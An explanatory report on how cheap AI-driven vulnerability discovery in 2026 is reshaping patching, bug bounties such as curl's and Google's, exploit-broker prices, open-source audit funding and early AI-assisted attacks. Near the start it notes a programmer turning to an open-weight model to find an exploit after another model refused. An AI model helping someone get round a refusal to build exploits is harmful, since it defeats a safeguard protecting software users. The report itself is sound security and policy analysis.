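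Partial secrecy may not work. In August the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy dealt with a flaw in some open-source software whose fix was public for discussion before the release. Willison (2026) reports that about ten minutes after the fix appeared, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving probes for that kind of flaw. Willison takes this as a sign that automated systems watch public code for fixes, but it could be a coincidence, since scanners constantly try common attacks on websites. Stronger evidence comes from Madhavapeddy's own test, in which he says his AI agents could find the exploit when he told them only roughly what the flaw was about (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). He used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro after Claude Fable refused.

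Keeping source code secret permanently would not solve the problem either. Mythos Preview built its Windows exploits from compiled programs, and Ament and colleagues expect open-weight models to get better at this too.

### What can protect users in the meantime?

Automatic updates shorten the second part of the gap, but most browsers finish installing them only when the user restarts the browser. Android Authority points out that people put this off because they don't want to interrupt what they are doing. In a hospital, a forced restart at the wrong moment could do more harm than a late patch. Software makers also release some updates gradually so they can stop a faulty one before it breaks every machine, but this gives attackers more time. Google released Chrome 152, with its 327 security fixes, over "days/weeks".

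An organization that can't patch yet may be able to block the attack at the network. For example, a company with the vulnerable version of FreeBSD could stop outsiders from reaching its file-sharing service, though employees who use the service from outside would lose access. Security teams can also put a filter in front of a web server to reject requests that look like a known attack, which they call virtual patching. They can do this within hours, without restarting the vulnerable program. But someone who understands the flaw has to write a rule that stops variations of the attack without blocking real customers. A published rule can also reveal the flaw, just as a fix can. Filters would probably have done little against GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, because the victim only had to open a web page.

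Xiao and colleagues consider reducing the number of flaws a more durable solution than patching them, and suggest rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors. Google is moving Chrome toward such languages, but rewriting old code takes years and doesn't help the owner of a router that will never get another update.

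## What happens to bug bounties when reports become cheap?

Bug bounty programs are dropping rewards for ordinary flaws and raising them for the hardest ones. In 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, and Nextcloud, the Internet Bug Bounty and part of Google's open-source program paused. Google meanwhile raised its top reward for breaking into a phone to $1.5 million. Curl now gets more accurate reports than it did when it paid for them, so a project can still receive valid reports after ending its bounty.

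### What does a bounty buy?

A software maker pays an auditor whether or not the auditor finds anything, but it pays bounties only for results, so outsiders go unpaid for searches that find nothing. Bounties also give people who find a flaw a legal way to earn money from it. Otherwise they might sell it to a criminal or to a broker, who buys ways into phones and computers and resells them, often to governments.

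When people searched by hand, the effort also kept out junk. Someone who had spent two days on a report had good reason to check it before sending it. Let R be the reward, c the cost of preparing a report and q the chance that the program accepts it. Sending the report pays off if

q × R > c

so the lowest chance worth trying is c / R. With a reward of $1,000 and $200 worth of work, that is 20%. If a model prepares the report for $5, it is 0.5%, or one in 200, and the program has to check the other 199.

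The table shows three invented months at a program that pays $1,000 per accepted vulnerability and spends $150 to check each report.

| | Reports made by hand | Cheap reports, mostly wrong | Cheap reports, more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to prepare a report | $200 | $5 | $5 |
| Reports | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Accepted vulnerabilities | 6 | 12 | 60 |
| Rewards | $6,000 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Checking | $3,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
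| Total cost | $9,000 | $72,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost per accepted vulnerability | $1,500 | $6,000 | $2,000 |

In the middle column, the senders spend $2,000 in total and earn $12,000, while the program spends $60,000 on checking. More accurate models bring the cost per vulnerability most of the way back down, but the monthly bill is still thirteen times what it was at the start. In a volunteer project, the volunteers do the checking in their own time.

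The last column also shows why a program might stop paying for reports. The program there spends $60,000 on rewards for reports that cost $2,000 to prepare. If it ran the same models itself, it would save nearly all of the reward money, but it would still have to do all the checking. Google already does some of its own searching, and one of its AI agents has found more than 500 flaws of a single type in the company's web applications, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

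Duplicate reports raise the cost per flaw. A bounty normally goes only to the first person who reports a flaw. If the 60 accepted reports describe just 20 different flaws, rewards fall to $20,000, but checking may still cost $60,000, for a total of $4,000 per flaw. The true cost would be somewhat lower, because a duplicate is usually quicker to judge than a new report. Duplicates also help with triage, because a flaw that three people have found independently should be among the first to be fixed.

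The gap between the cost of finding possible vulnerabilities and the cost of checking them was even larger in a real scan. The security company Contrast Security calculated that scanning an application of 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, cites the scan in his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026).

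### How did curl's reports change?

Curl started its bounty in April 2019 with HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for many software makers. By September 2025, curl was getting three or four reports a week, as Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Someone on the seven-person security team usually replied within an hour. Assessing a report then took hours to several days and typically involved several people. Only a small fraction of reports turned out to be vulnerabilities.

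Many of the other reports described bugs that AI had made up. Stenberg calls these reports "slop". One example in his slides attributed the bug to a function that did not exist, and described a debugging session and a crash that never happened. A maintainer still had to check all of this before rejecting the report.

AI tools could already do much better work when used carefully. In October 2025, while curl was also receiving many false reports, its maintainers finished reviewing 809 possible problems that the firms ZeroPath and AISLE had found with AI. About 15% of them, or roughly 120, were real, and curl fixed them, according to Stenberg's weekly report of October 17.

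Curl ended its bug bounty on January 31, 2026. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said the reward had tempted people to invent problems "in bad faith", which overloaded the maintainers. The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, but soon decided this was a mistake and moved them back on March 1, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

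From then on, the reports were better and more frequent. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the volume at about double the 2025 rate. About 15–16% of the reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the surge in AI reports. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026).

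When someone asked what curl had done to stop the junk reports, Stenberg, who posts online as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Curl had in fact removed its bounty a month earlier, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the change. People from more than 25 other projects told him they were seeing the same trend, and they had not all ended a bounty at the same time.

The load rose again in October 2026. On October 9, curl had 24 vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for one release cycle, even though this cycle was two weeks shorter than usual (Stenberg's weekly report, October 9). Soon after the release on October 14, about ten new reports a day arrived for several days, and by October 24 the project had confirmed another 13 vulnerabilities (Stenberg's weekly report, October 24).

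Ten reports a day is about twenty times the rate of September 2025. According to Stenberg's slides, assessment takes "hours to days per issue", and better reports take longer, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. If each report took three hours of work in total, a week at that rate would require 210 hours, or 30 hours for each member of a seven-person team. In the slides, Stenberg also mentions duplicates, which he attributes to several people running the same tools. It is unclear what share of curl's reports are duplicates, but he noticed in April that AI was producing duplicates more detailed than people would write.

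The reports are now mostly right about what the code does, but they still exaggerate the danger. Anthropic's scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl in November, and the maintainers accepted five (11%). Another 36 (80%) were real bugs that did not affect security. Stenberg notes that this share averaged about 43% for vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Part of the difference is because curl has raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. One report got the issue backwards, and its proposed change would have created the flaw it warned about.

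People have reasons to report bugs even without payment. A company can use its reports for publicity, as AISLE (2026) did when it advertised its six CVEs in curl as "more than 2x the nearest AI security platform". A CVE entry can also help an individual find work. Both benefits depend on the number of CVEs, not their importance, so they encourage exaggeration much as a bounty does.

### What did other programs change?

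Google kept its largest bounties and changed what it pays for. It paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, according to TechRadar. The average was about $23,000 per researcher. In April 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, Google revised its Android and Chrome rewards to focus on serious flaws. The Android rewards also focus on kinds of flaws that AI tools find harder to detect.

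Google's new maximum reward of $1.5 million is for a complete attack on a Pixel phone that needs no action from the user, defeats the phone's Titan M2 security chip and keeps its access. Google pays up to $750,000 for the same attack without lasting access, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*. A complete attack on Chrome's main process earns up to $250,000, plus a bonus of up to $250,128 for defeating one of Chrome's memory protections.

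Google also cut some other rewards. In a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, it said a single report might earn less but that it expected to pay out more in total in 2026. This makes sense if bounties pay for scarce effort. Finding an ordinary flaw no longer takes scarce effort, but as of April, a full attack on a phone still took rare skill.

Google's program for its own open-source software, such as the programming language Go, had more trouble. In March, Google began to demand stronger proof for some reports and dropped the rewards for some less serious flaws. In the statement quoted by CSO Online (2026), Google sets a standard of proof and doesn't mention who or what found the flaw, although CSO Online described the change as a ban on AI-generated submissions. On October 1 the program stopped taking reports of flaws in the software itself, but it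 still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning how the software is built and delivered. Google said the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund to protect shared open-source code, paused its payouts. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them. HackerOne said the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them had changed, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

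| Program | Change in 2026 | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| curl | Ended rewards on January 31 | Accepts reports but never pays (October) |
| Google: Android and Chrome | Higher top rewards, lower rewards for some other reports | New rates in force (April) |
| Google: open-source software | Stopped taking reports of flaws in the software on October 1 | Paused, with news promised for early 2027 (October) |
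| Internet Bug Bounty | Stopped taking new submissions in spring | Paused (April) |
| Nextcloud | Stopped its bounty in April because of low-quality reports | Paused, hoping to relaunch (spring) |

### Which remedies keep out bad reports?

Requiring a working proof used to filter reports well because proofs were hard to make. Google's March rules required a merged patch or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automatic testing service for open-source projects, but half a year later Google still had to pause the program. This isn't a full test of whether requiring proof still works, because the rules covered only some categories of report. But Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that producing a proof used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "just a prompt or two".

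Maintainers can still use a proof to catch invented crashes, which may be one reason curl's false reports have practically disappeared since spring. But a proof can't show that a bug matters. Anthropic's 45 reports to curl included tests that reproduced the problems, and the maintainers still had to determine that 36 of them had no effect on security.

Paying for fixes directs the money to work that maintainers would otherwise have to do themselves. Google now points people to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. How much this helps depends on which work takes a project the most time. Stenberg says in his slides that once curl has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick, so at curl a reward for patches would pay for the easier part. It could also start a second flood, this time of patches. In October, after a steep rise in AI-assisted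 code changes, curl cut the number of changes each contributor may have open at once to two. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their AI agents have made.

A deposit makes the sender share the risk. Suppose a sender pays d with each report and loses it if the program rejects the report. Sending it then pays off only if q is greater than

(c + d) / (R + d)

When the reward is $1,000 and a report costs $5, a report is worth trying if it has at least a 0.5% chance of earning the reward. A $50 deposit raises that minimum to about 5%, and a $150 deposit, which covers the full cost of checking, raises it to about 13%. Cutting the reward to $100 without a deposit would also raise the minimum to 5%, but would drive away anyone who searches by hand.

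It is hard to decide who should lose the deposit. If only accepted vulnerabilities earned a refund, Anthropic would have lost 40 deposits on its curl reports, even though 41 of the 45 pointed to something that needed fixing. At $50 each, that is $2,000, which Anthropic would hardly notice. But a student with one good finding might not risk $50 on a stranger's judgment, especially if the stranger keeps the money when he rejects the report. And if a project offers no reward, people have little reason to pay a deposit, so many would publish the flaw or forget about it.

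Limits based on reputation avoid the money problem. A program could allow newcomers one open report and give more to people whose earlier reports held up. Newcomers would then have to pick their best finding, which does some of the triage. But anyone can open a second account, and the rule delays a skilled newcomer who has found a serious flaw as much as it delays a spammer. Banning AI is hardly an alternative, since Stenberg says all of the hundreds of reports curl received in the preceding months involved it to some extent.

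Ending payment seems to reduce junk reports but not the total number. In March, curl's reports were improving without a reward. That month, submissions to the bounty company Bugcrowd more than quadrupled within three weeks, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Google's paying program was still getting mostly invalid automated reports in October. This suggests money attracts bad reports, though the programs differ in what they cover. Anyone can download curl and test a claim on their own machine, which isn't possible with a company's internal systems.

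Closing to all reports at least gives maintainers a rest. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ignored the one sent to his private address. He called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the team could work on features and documentation again. No commercial users bought a support contract to stay covered, so he concluded that they weren't worried. When curl reopened, he didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything, and he expected a queue of saved-up reports with more duplicates than usual.

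Since October 26, curl has tried a different approach, asking people to post reports of low- or medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. He hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. A public list should also reduce duplicates, since people can see what others have sent.

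The drawback is a longer patch gap, because attackers can read about a minor flaw before a fix exists. Stenberg accepts this as unfortunate but unavoidable. The curl project can't ignore minor flaws either, because someone who finds one can appeal within the CVE system and get an entry from another party.

### Will finders sell to brokers instead?

Brokers pay far more than bounties do, but for a different product. The broker Crowdfense advertised $5–7 million for an iPhone zero-day in 2024. It offered up to $5 million for Android and $3 million for Chrome, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Google's top reward for a Pixel phone is less than a third of Crowdfense's Android price. Its $250,000 reward for Chrome is a twelfth of Crowdfense's price, or about a sixth with the full bonus. Brokers expect exclusive use of a reliable attack that victims don't notice, while a bounty often requires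 only enough evidence for the software maker to act.

Pesoli and colleagues' 2026 paper still relies on the 2024 price list. Such lists show what brokers publicly offer, not what they end up paying, so outsiders can't easily tell how AI has affected prices since. Pesoli and colleagues warn against inferring prices from the cost of running a model, because prices also depend on how useful and rare the item is, the legal risk, and what else the buyer could use. Prices have risen in the past when software became harder to attack, and they can fall when sellers offer too much of the same thing.

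If AI makes complete attacks cheap to build, more people can offer them, which pushes their prices down, but if defenders use AI to remove flaws, attacks become rarer, which pushes prices up. Prices also depend on how long an attack keeps working, because defenders may find and fix one of the flaws it needs.

Suppose an attack on a phone needs three flaws, and each has a 1% chance per month of being fixed. The attack then lasts almost three years on average. If cheaper auditing raises each chance to 5%, it lasts about seven months. A buyer who values access at $150,000 a month would pay up to about $5 million for the attack in the first case but only about $1 million in the second. Google's $1.5 million bounty would then be the better offer, so faster discovery by defenders could draw even top sellers toward bounties.

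But a buyer who needs year-round access would have to replace the attack almost five times as often. An intelligence agency with no other way in might keep paying $5 million each time. Its yearly spending would rise from about $1.8 million to $8.6 million, and brokers would have more business. Which effect is stronger depends on how many buyers have cheaper alternatives, such as stolen passwords.

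Most finders never face this choice, because the typical curl report describes a minor flaw or an ordinary bug, for which no broker would pay millions. When a bounty closes, the finder can still report the flaw for free, publish it, keep quiet or use it in an attack. Curl's many unpaid reports show that plenty of people report flaws for free, but not how many keep quiet or use them in attacks.

Someone who finds a flaw and doesn't report it does less damage now than when people searched by hand, as long as others are searching the same code. Stenberg assumes that if curl hadn't asked Anthropic for a scan, someone else would have found and reported the same problems. That is reasonable for curl, which AI security firms compete to audit. For a small library that nobody else is scanning, a $500 reward might still determine whether the maintainers hear of a flaw.

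## Who can pay for a thorough audit?

Large software makers can pay for thorough audits of their own code, and states that want to attack it probably can too. Most volunteer projects can't, so they rely on free model use from AI companies. As searching gets cheaper, the main expense becomes paying people to check the findings and fix the flaws, and only a small part of the subsidies goes to that work.

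### What can each group spend?

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in model use, which makes a convenient unit for comparing budgets.

| Money | Amount | Searches at $20,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation's income, 2024 | $292 million | about 14,600 | Zorz |
| Google's bug bounties, 2025 | over $17 million | over 850 | Pesoli and colleagues |
| Advertised price of one iPhone zero-day, 2024 | $5–7 million | 250–350 | Pesoli and colleagues |
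| Apache Software Foundation's income, 2024 | $2.4 million | about 119 | Zorz |

None of these sums is an audit budget, since the Linux Foundation spends its income on many things besides security, and bounties are only part of what Google spends on finding flaws. The Apache Software Foundation, which runs on volunteers and sponsors, looks after hundreds of projects, but its whole income would pay for only 119 searches. Many important projects have less money. Nearly half of critical open-source software depends on one or two low-paid maintainers, according to *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026).

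Ordinary companies rarely publish what they spend on auditing code. Many write little software of their own, so their main expense is dealing with other people's fixes. Microsoft's November update covered 1,252 vulnerabilities, according to Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026). For each one, security teams had to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk that the fix would disrupt other software. At five minutes per flaw, that would take over 100 hours, though few companies use every affected product.

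Criminal groups don't publish accounts either, so the best evidence is what an attack costs. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 in model use per version, after more than $100,000 of preparation. According to a post on the blog jyn.dev, the hardware to run GLM-5.3-Flash costs an estimated $5,000 to $15,000, which some individuals could pay from their savings. In a test cited there, the model wrote about 20 tokens a second on a $6,000 graphics card. Running nonstop for a year, that card would produce about 630 million tokens. Cloudflare would charge about $315 for them, plus the price of whatever the model reads. The main benefit of owning the hardware is therefore privacy. Some criminals also use illicitly resold access to stronger models.

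Intelligence agencies keep their budgets secret, but exploit brokers' prices give a rough idea of what they can spend. A buyer who can pay $5–7 million for one way into an iPhone could instead fund hundreds of searches like the one on OpenBSD.

### What would it cost to audit 10,000 projects?

At $20,000 per project, the model use for auditing 10,000 open-source projects once would cost $200 million, twice the $100 million in credits that Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing. At a hundredth of that price, it would cost $2 million.

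Most projects would cost less to audit than the higher figure, because OpenBSD is a whole operating system. Some searches have already cost close to the lower figure. Korda and Evron spent an average of $183 per project on eight projects, and *Revelio* spent about $43 per project on seven, though it looks only for memory errors. Neither search was as thorough as a thousand runs of Mythos Preview.

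The total also has to include the cost of people's time. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found about 23,000 candidate flaws, so 20 per project is a reasonable assumption. The other numbers are invented: checking a candidate costs $150, 15 of the 20 are real, and a maintainer needs four hours at $100 an hour to fix each flaw and release the fix.

| | At $20,000 per search | At $200 per search |
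|---|---|---|
| Model use | $200 million | $2 million |
| Checking 200,000 candidates | $30 million | $30 million |
| Fixing 150,000 flaws | $60 million | $60 million |
| Total | $290 million | $92 million |

The cost of the search falls by 99%, but the total cost falls by only 68%, and 98% of what remains pays for people's work. The fixes alone take 600,000 hours, a year's work for about 300 full-time engineers who already know the code.

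### Why isn't one audit enough?

An audit goes out of date as programmers change the code. OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8, three of which were only days old when Google fixed them, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). With only one audit a year, a new flaw would sit in the code for six months on average before anyone looked for it.

An audit also goes out of date as models improve. Opus 4.6 searched Firefox in early 2026 but missed most of the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found soon afterwards. Attackers eventually get the better models too, so code that was safe from them last year may not be safe now.

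Scanning only the changes saves money. If a project changes 1% of its code each week, scanning those changes for a year costs about half as much as one full search. Suppose it also gets a full search whenever a much better model comes out, say three times a year. For 10,000 projects, model use would then cost about $700 million a year at the higher price and $7 million at the lower one. Scans of changes can miss flaws that arise from how new code interacts with old code, which is another reason for occasional full searches. The cost of checking and fixing flaws should grow more slowly than the number of searches, because a repeat search usually finds fewer flaws unless the model is much better.

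### Who pays when everyone benefits?

Zorz cites a Harvard Business School estimate that companies would spend 3.5 times more on software without open source. But most users never pay for it, and funding an audit runs into the free-rider problem, because each company is better off if another one pays.

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same library, and its flaws will cost each of them $500 on average. With the numbers above, an audit and repairs cost $29,000: $20,000 for the search, $3,000 for checking and $6,000 for fixes. The companies would save $500,000 between them, but no single company would spend $29,000 to avoid a $500 loss.

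A cheaper search can leave the maintainer with too many reports and still no thorough audit. If the price of the search falls to $200, the full job still costs $9,200, so no company would pay for it alone. But the search alone now costs less than $500, so a company might run it and send the maintainer whatever comes out. If 50 companies do this, the maintainer receives 1,000 unchecked candidates, many of them duplicates, and nobody has paid for the $9,000 of checking and fixing.

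Pesoli and colleagues propose that whoever runs the search should also pay to check the findings and prepare the patches. They would judge such programs by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. A very large company may pay for this work voluntarily, because it could lose far more than $29,000 to a flaw in a library it uses throughout its business, and the library's smaller users would then benefit for free.

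Companies can also pool their money. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, whose 19 founding members include Amazon, Google, JPMorganChase and Vodafone. The members provide staff and funding for a shared team, which is supposed to send maintainers a single set of coordinated reports. If a critical package has no active maintainer, the team will fix it. Another coalition, Athena, led by the security company Chainguard, removes duplicates and sends reports in batches. By late June it had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Maintainers still have to accept the patches, so these figures don't show how many flaws have been fixed.

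Attackers don't have a free-rider problem, because a criminal who pays for a search keeps all the money made from the flaw. The criminal also needs only one target. If defenders audit 9,000 of the 10,000 projects, the criminal can choose one of the other 1,000. That matters less if defenders started with the most widely used projects, because a flaw in one of the rest gives access to fewer victims.

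### What do the subsidies pay for?

The largest subsidies come from the companies that sell the models, and most of the value is in model use.

| Program (2026) | Amount | Form | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint industry grant, March | $12.5 million | Grants | Open-source security, through two funders |
| Project Glasswing, April | up to $100 million | Credits | Selected makers of critical software |
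| Glasswing donations, April | $4 million | Cash | Open-source foundations |
| Defender Advantage Fund, August | $35 million | Credits | Organizations that help secure open source |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September | $1 billion | Subsidized access, training and support | Essential services, nonprofits, maintainers and others |

Glasswing's launch partners include Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Anthropic. These companies could have paid for their own searches, but the argument for including them is that an early fix in their software protects billions of people. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, which had to meet certain requirements first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The open-source security foundations in the program also received credits.

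According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the cash went to Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, and the Open Source Security Foundation. The other $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation and equaled more than 60% of its 2024 income. The foundation says it used the money to start an AI program that is meant to run for at least three years and has a funding goal of $10 million. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation also manage the $12.5 million that the Linux Foundation (2026) had announced in March, from donors including Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

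Anthropic's August fund is meant to pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work so that other projects can copy it, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic will start with a few large pilot grants, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), so most small projects can benefit only through an organization that gets one.

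OpenAI's billion-dollar program is ten times as large as Glasswing's credits and is meant for defenders with less money. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and power utilities, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. Much of the money will probably go toward protecting these organizations' own systems, since the program also covers tasks such as analyzing suspicious activity. OpenAI wants recipients to use the money within six months, by about March 2027. Eligible organizations have to apply, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither funding nor access.

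These amounts are mostly commitments, and a dollar in credits is worth less than a dollar in cash. Credits cost the seller only the computing power behind them, and the recipient can't use them to pay a programmer. But credits buy more when prices fall. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to Glasswing participants at $25 per million input tokens, and its successor costs $8. If recipients can spend leftover credits on the newer model, they now get about three times as many input tokens.

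Public money is harder to find. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is paying for research on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, to learn which flaws its developers could safely repair in public, according to the OpenJS Foundation's *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS*. A US executive order is inadequate because it is voluntary and unfunded, according to the post on jyn.dev. The post's main concern is hospitals and local governments, which are unlikely to get money for security elsewhere.

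### Does the money reach people?

Alpha-Omega pays for 26 security engineers who work inside 11 open-source communities, including those of PHP, Rust, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. They check findings, help write fixes and take over when reports suddenly pile up. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* (short for "Security Engineers in Residence") projects that they will validate, triage or repair about 7,300 findings in six months, which would be around 11 per engineer per week. The projection is extrapolated from two-week surveys of the engineers themselves, and it counts findings that were only triaged the same as those that were fixed.

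The website software Drupal has had such help, with a funded team working alongside its volunteers. The project issued 256 security advisories from June through October 2026, according to Alpha-Omega. That is more than in the previous two and a half years combined. Part of the increase came from AI finding more flaws, but the volunteers would have struggled to handle so many alone. Still, 26 engineers are few compared with the 300 person-years of repairs in the invented example.

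OpenAI pays for skilled labor too. In Patch the Planet, engineers from Trail of Bits check every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it, then write patches and tests. The projects receive ChatGPT subscriptions and credits, and conditional access to OpenAI's security scanner. OpenAI puts its total support for open source at $17 million in credits and direct help. Patch the Planet has identified 858 issues across 41 projects and produced 263 patches, 143 of which maintainers have accepted.

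Most of this money goes to specialists who work with the maintainers, and the maintainers still have to review the patches. Paying specialists may well be more efficient, since an experienced security engineer can help several projects in a month, but it doesn't give a volunteer with a full-time job more time to review patches. The OpenJS Foundation started a program in September that includes money for maintainer support, along with bounties and the coordination of CVE entries.

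Two months later its director, Robin Bender Ginn, told Politico Europe, "We're running on fumes." Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026) quotes both her and Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, who fears that people won't care enough to act. PHP's flaws had made headlines a month earlier. The language powers nearly 70% of websites, as Quintin (2026) notes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, so if publicity alone could bring in money, it would probably do so for PHP.

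### Do cheap models remove the inequality?

Cheap models remove much of the inequality in who can afford to search code for flaws, at least for kinds of code where they do nearly as well as expensive ones. A maintainer who could never spend $20,000 on an audit may be able to spend $200. A small budget is still a serious handicap for compiled Windows code, where GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna found only 4.

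Access to the strongest models also depends on more than price. Since August, companies with a Claude Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 at the normal token price. They see the findings and suggested fixes but can't prompt the model directly, which makes the model harder to misuse. A volunteer without such a plan needs a subsidized program or has to use a cheaper model.

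Someone also has to set up the search. Pesoli and colleagues point out that users of open-weight models don't pay a seller, but they do pay for computers, engineering, maintenance and checking. A large company can assign a team to this work, while a volunteer has to learn it or find someone who knows how.

AI is making this part cheaper as well. Engineers at Trail of Bits used OpenAI's models to build a complete setup for fuzzing dozens of entry points in less than a day, and estimate that doing it by hand would have taken at least several weeks. Anthropic gives its harness to qualifying customers' security teams on request, and Cisco has published a specification for a system like its own. Once one project has a good harness, others can adapt it, so a grant for shared tools can help many projects. Attackers can also share and sell tools, and can reuse them on every target.

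Knowledge of a particular project is much harder to share. A scanner may report that a program runs any command a user gives it, which is a serious flaw in a web form but normal for a command line. According to Alpha-Omega, Jacob Finkelman of the Rust Foundation found that even one sentence about what a project is for helps AI scanners judge which reports matter. Writing that sentence takes little time, but it has to be done by someone who knows the project, and the same person has to decide whether a fix will break something users rely on. An attacker doesn't need most of this knowledge, because they can try an exploit on a private copy to see whether it works.

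## What have attacks in 2026 shown so far?

Attacks by people using AI rose sharply in the fall of 2026, but most used leaked passwords, missing access checks and other familiar weaknesses. In the laboratory, models had found zero-days in well-audited software and built exploits from new patches within hours, but most of the attacks in the official warnings were simpler. The attackers used AI to try every ordinary way into poorly protected systems, quickly and at low cost.

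### The baseline from 2025

Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, 48% of them in products for businesses, according to Pesoli and colleagues. VulnCheck found that attackers used about 29% of newly exploited flaws on or before the day their CVE entry appeared. Not all of these were zero-days, since a fix can come out before the CVE entry. The first known attacks using the other 71% came after the flaws were public.

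Attackers did not exploit most serious flaws. Chauvin counted about 17 new flaws rated critical for every flaw that CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. CISA's list also includes older and less severe flaws, so this ratio doesn't mean that attackers used one critical flaw in 17.

Many break-ins involve no software flaw. In Verizon's 2025 report, 20% of break-ins began with an exploited flaw and 16% with phishing, meaning deceptive messages. Misused credentials accounted for a larger share than phishing. The security firm Mandiant traced 33% of the break-ins with a known starting point to an exploited flaw, 16% to stolen credentials and 14% to phishing emails. Neither firm's exploitation figure separates zero-days from N-days.

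### When did attacks start to rise?

Software makers released patches at record rates through the summer of 2026, but attacks did not rise comparably, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on September 22. By early November, experts had still seen no matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), although the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month.

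Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The two statements can both be true. If existing criminal groups switch to AI tools, AI-assisted attacks can multiply while the total number of attacks changes much less. Victims may also take weeks to notice and report a break-in. The NCSC's announcement gave no figure for the rise.

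Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. The table combines figures for Japan from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

| Period | Reports of unauthorized access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
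| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | under 200 a month | under 7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| October 1–16, 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate of reports in October was five times September's, but the number of separate attacks may have grown much less. *Double Trouble* notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers, each of which may file a report. At September's rate, 16 days would have brought about 160 reports. Ten attacks on cloud providers, each affecting 67 customers, would account for the rest. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports a similar case in the United States in November, when attackers used a flaw in the website tool Optimizely to put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organizations.

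The Japanese figures are preliminary and leave out financial and telecom companies. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI.

On December 5, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. (An executive order requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The FBI did not name the victims or the attackers. CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

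### What are the attackers using?

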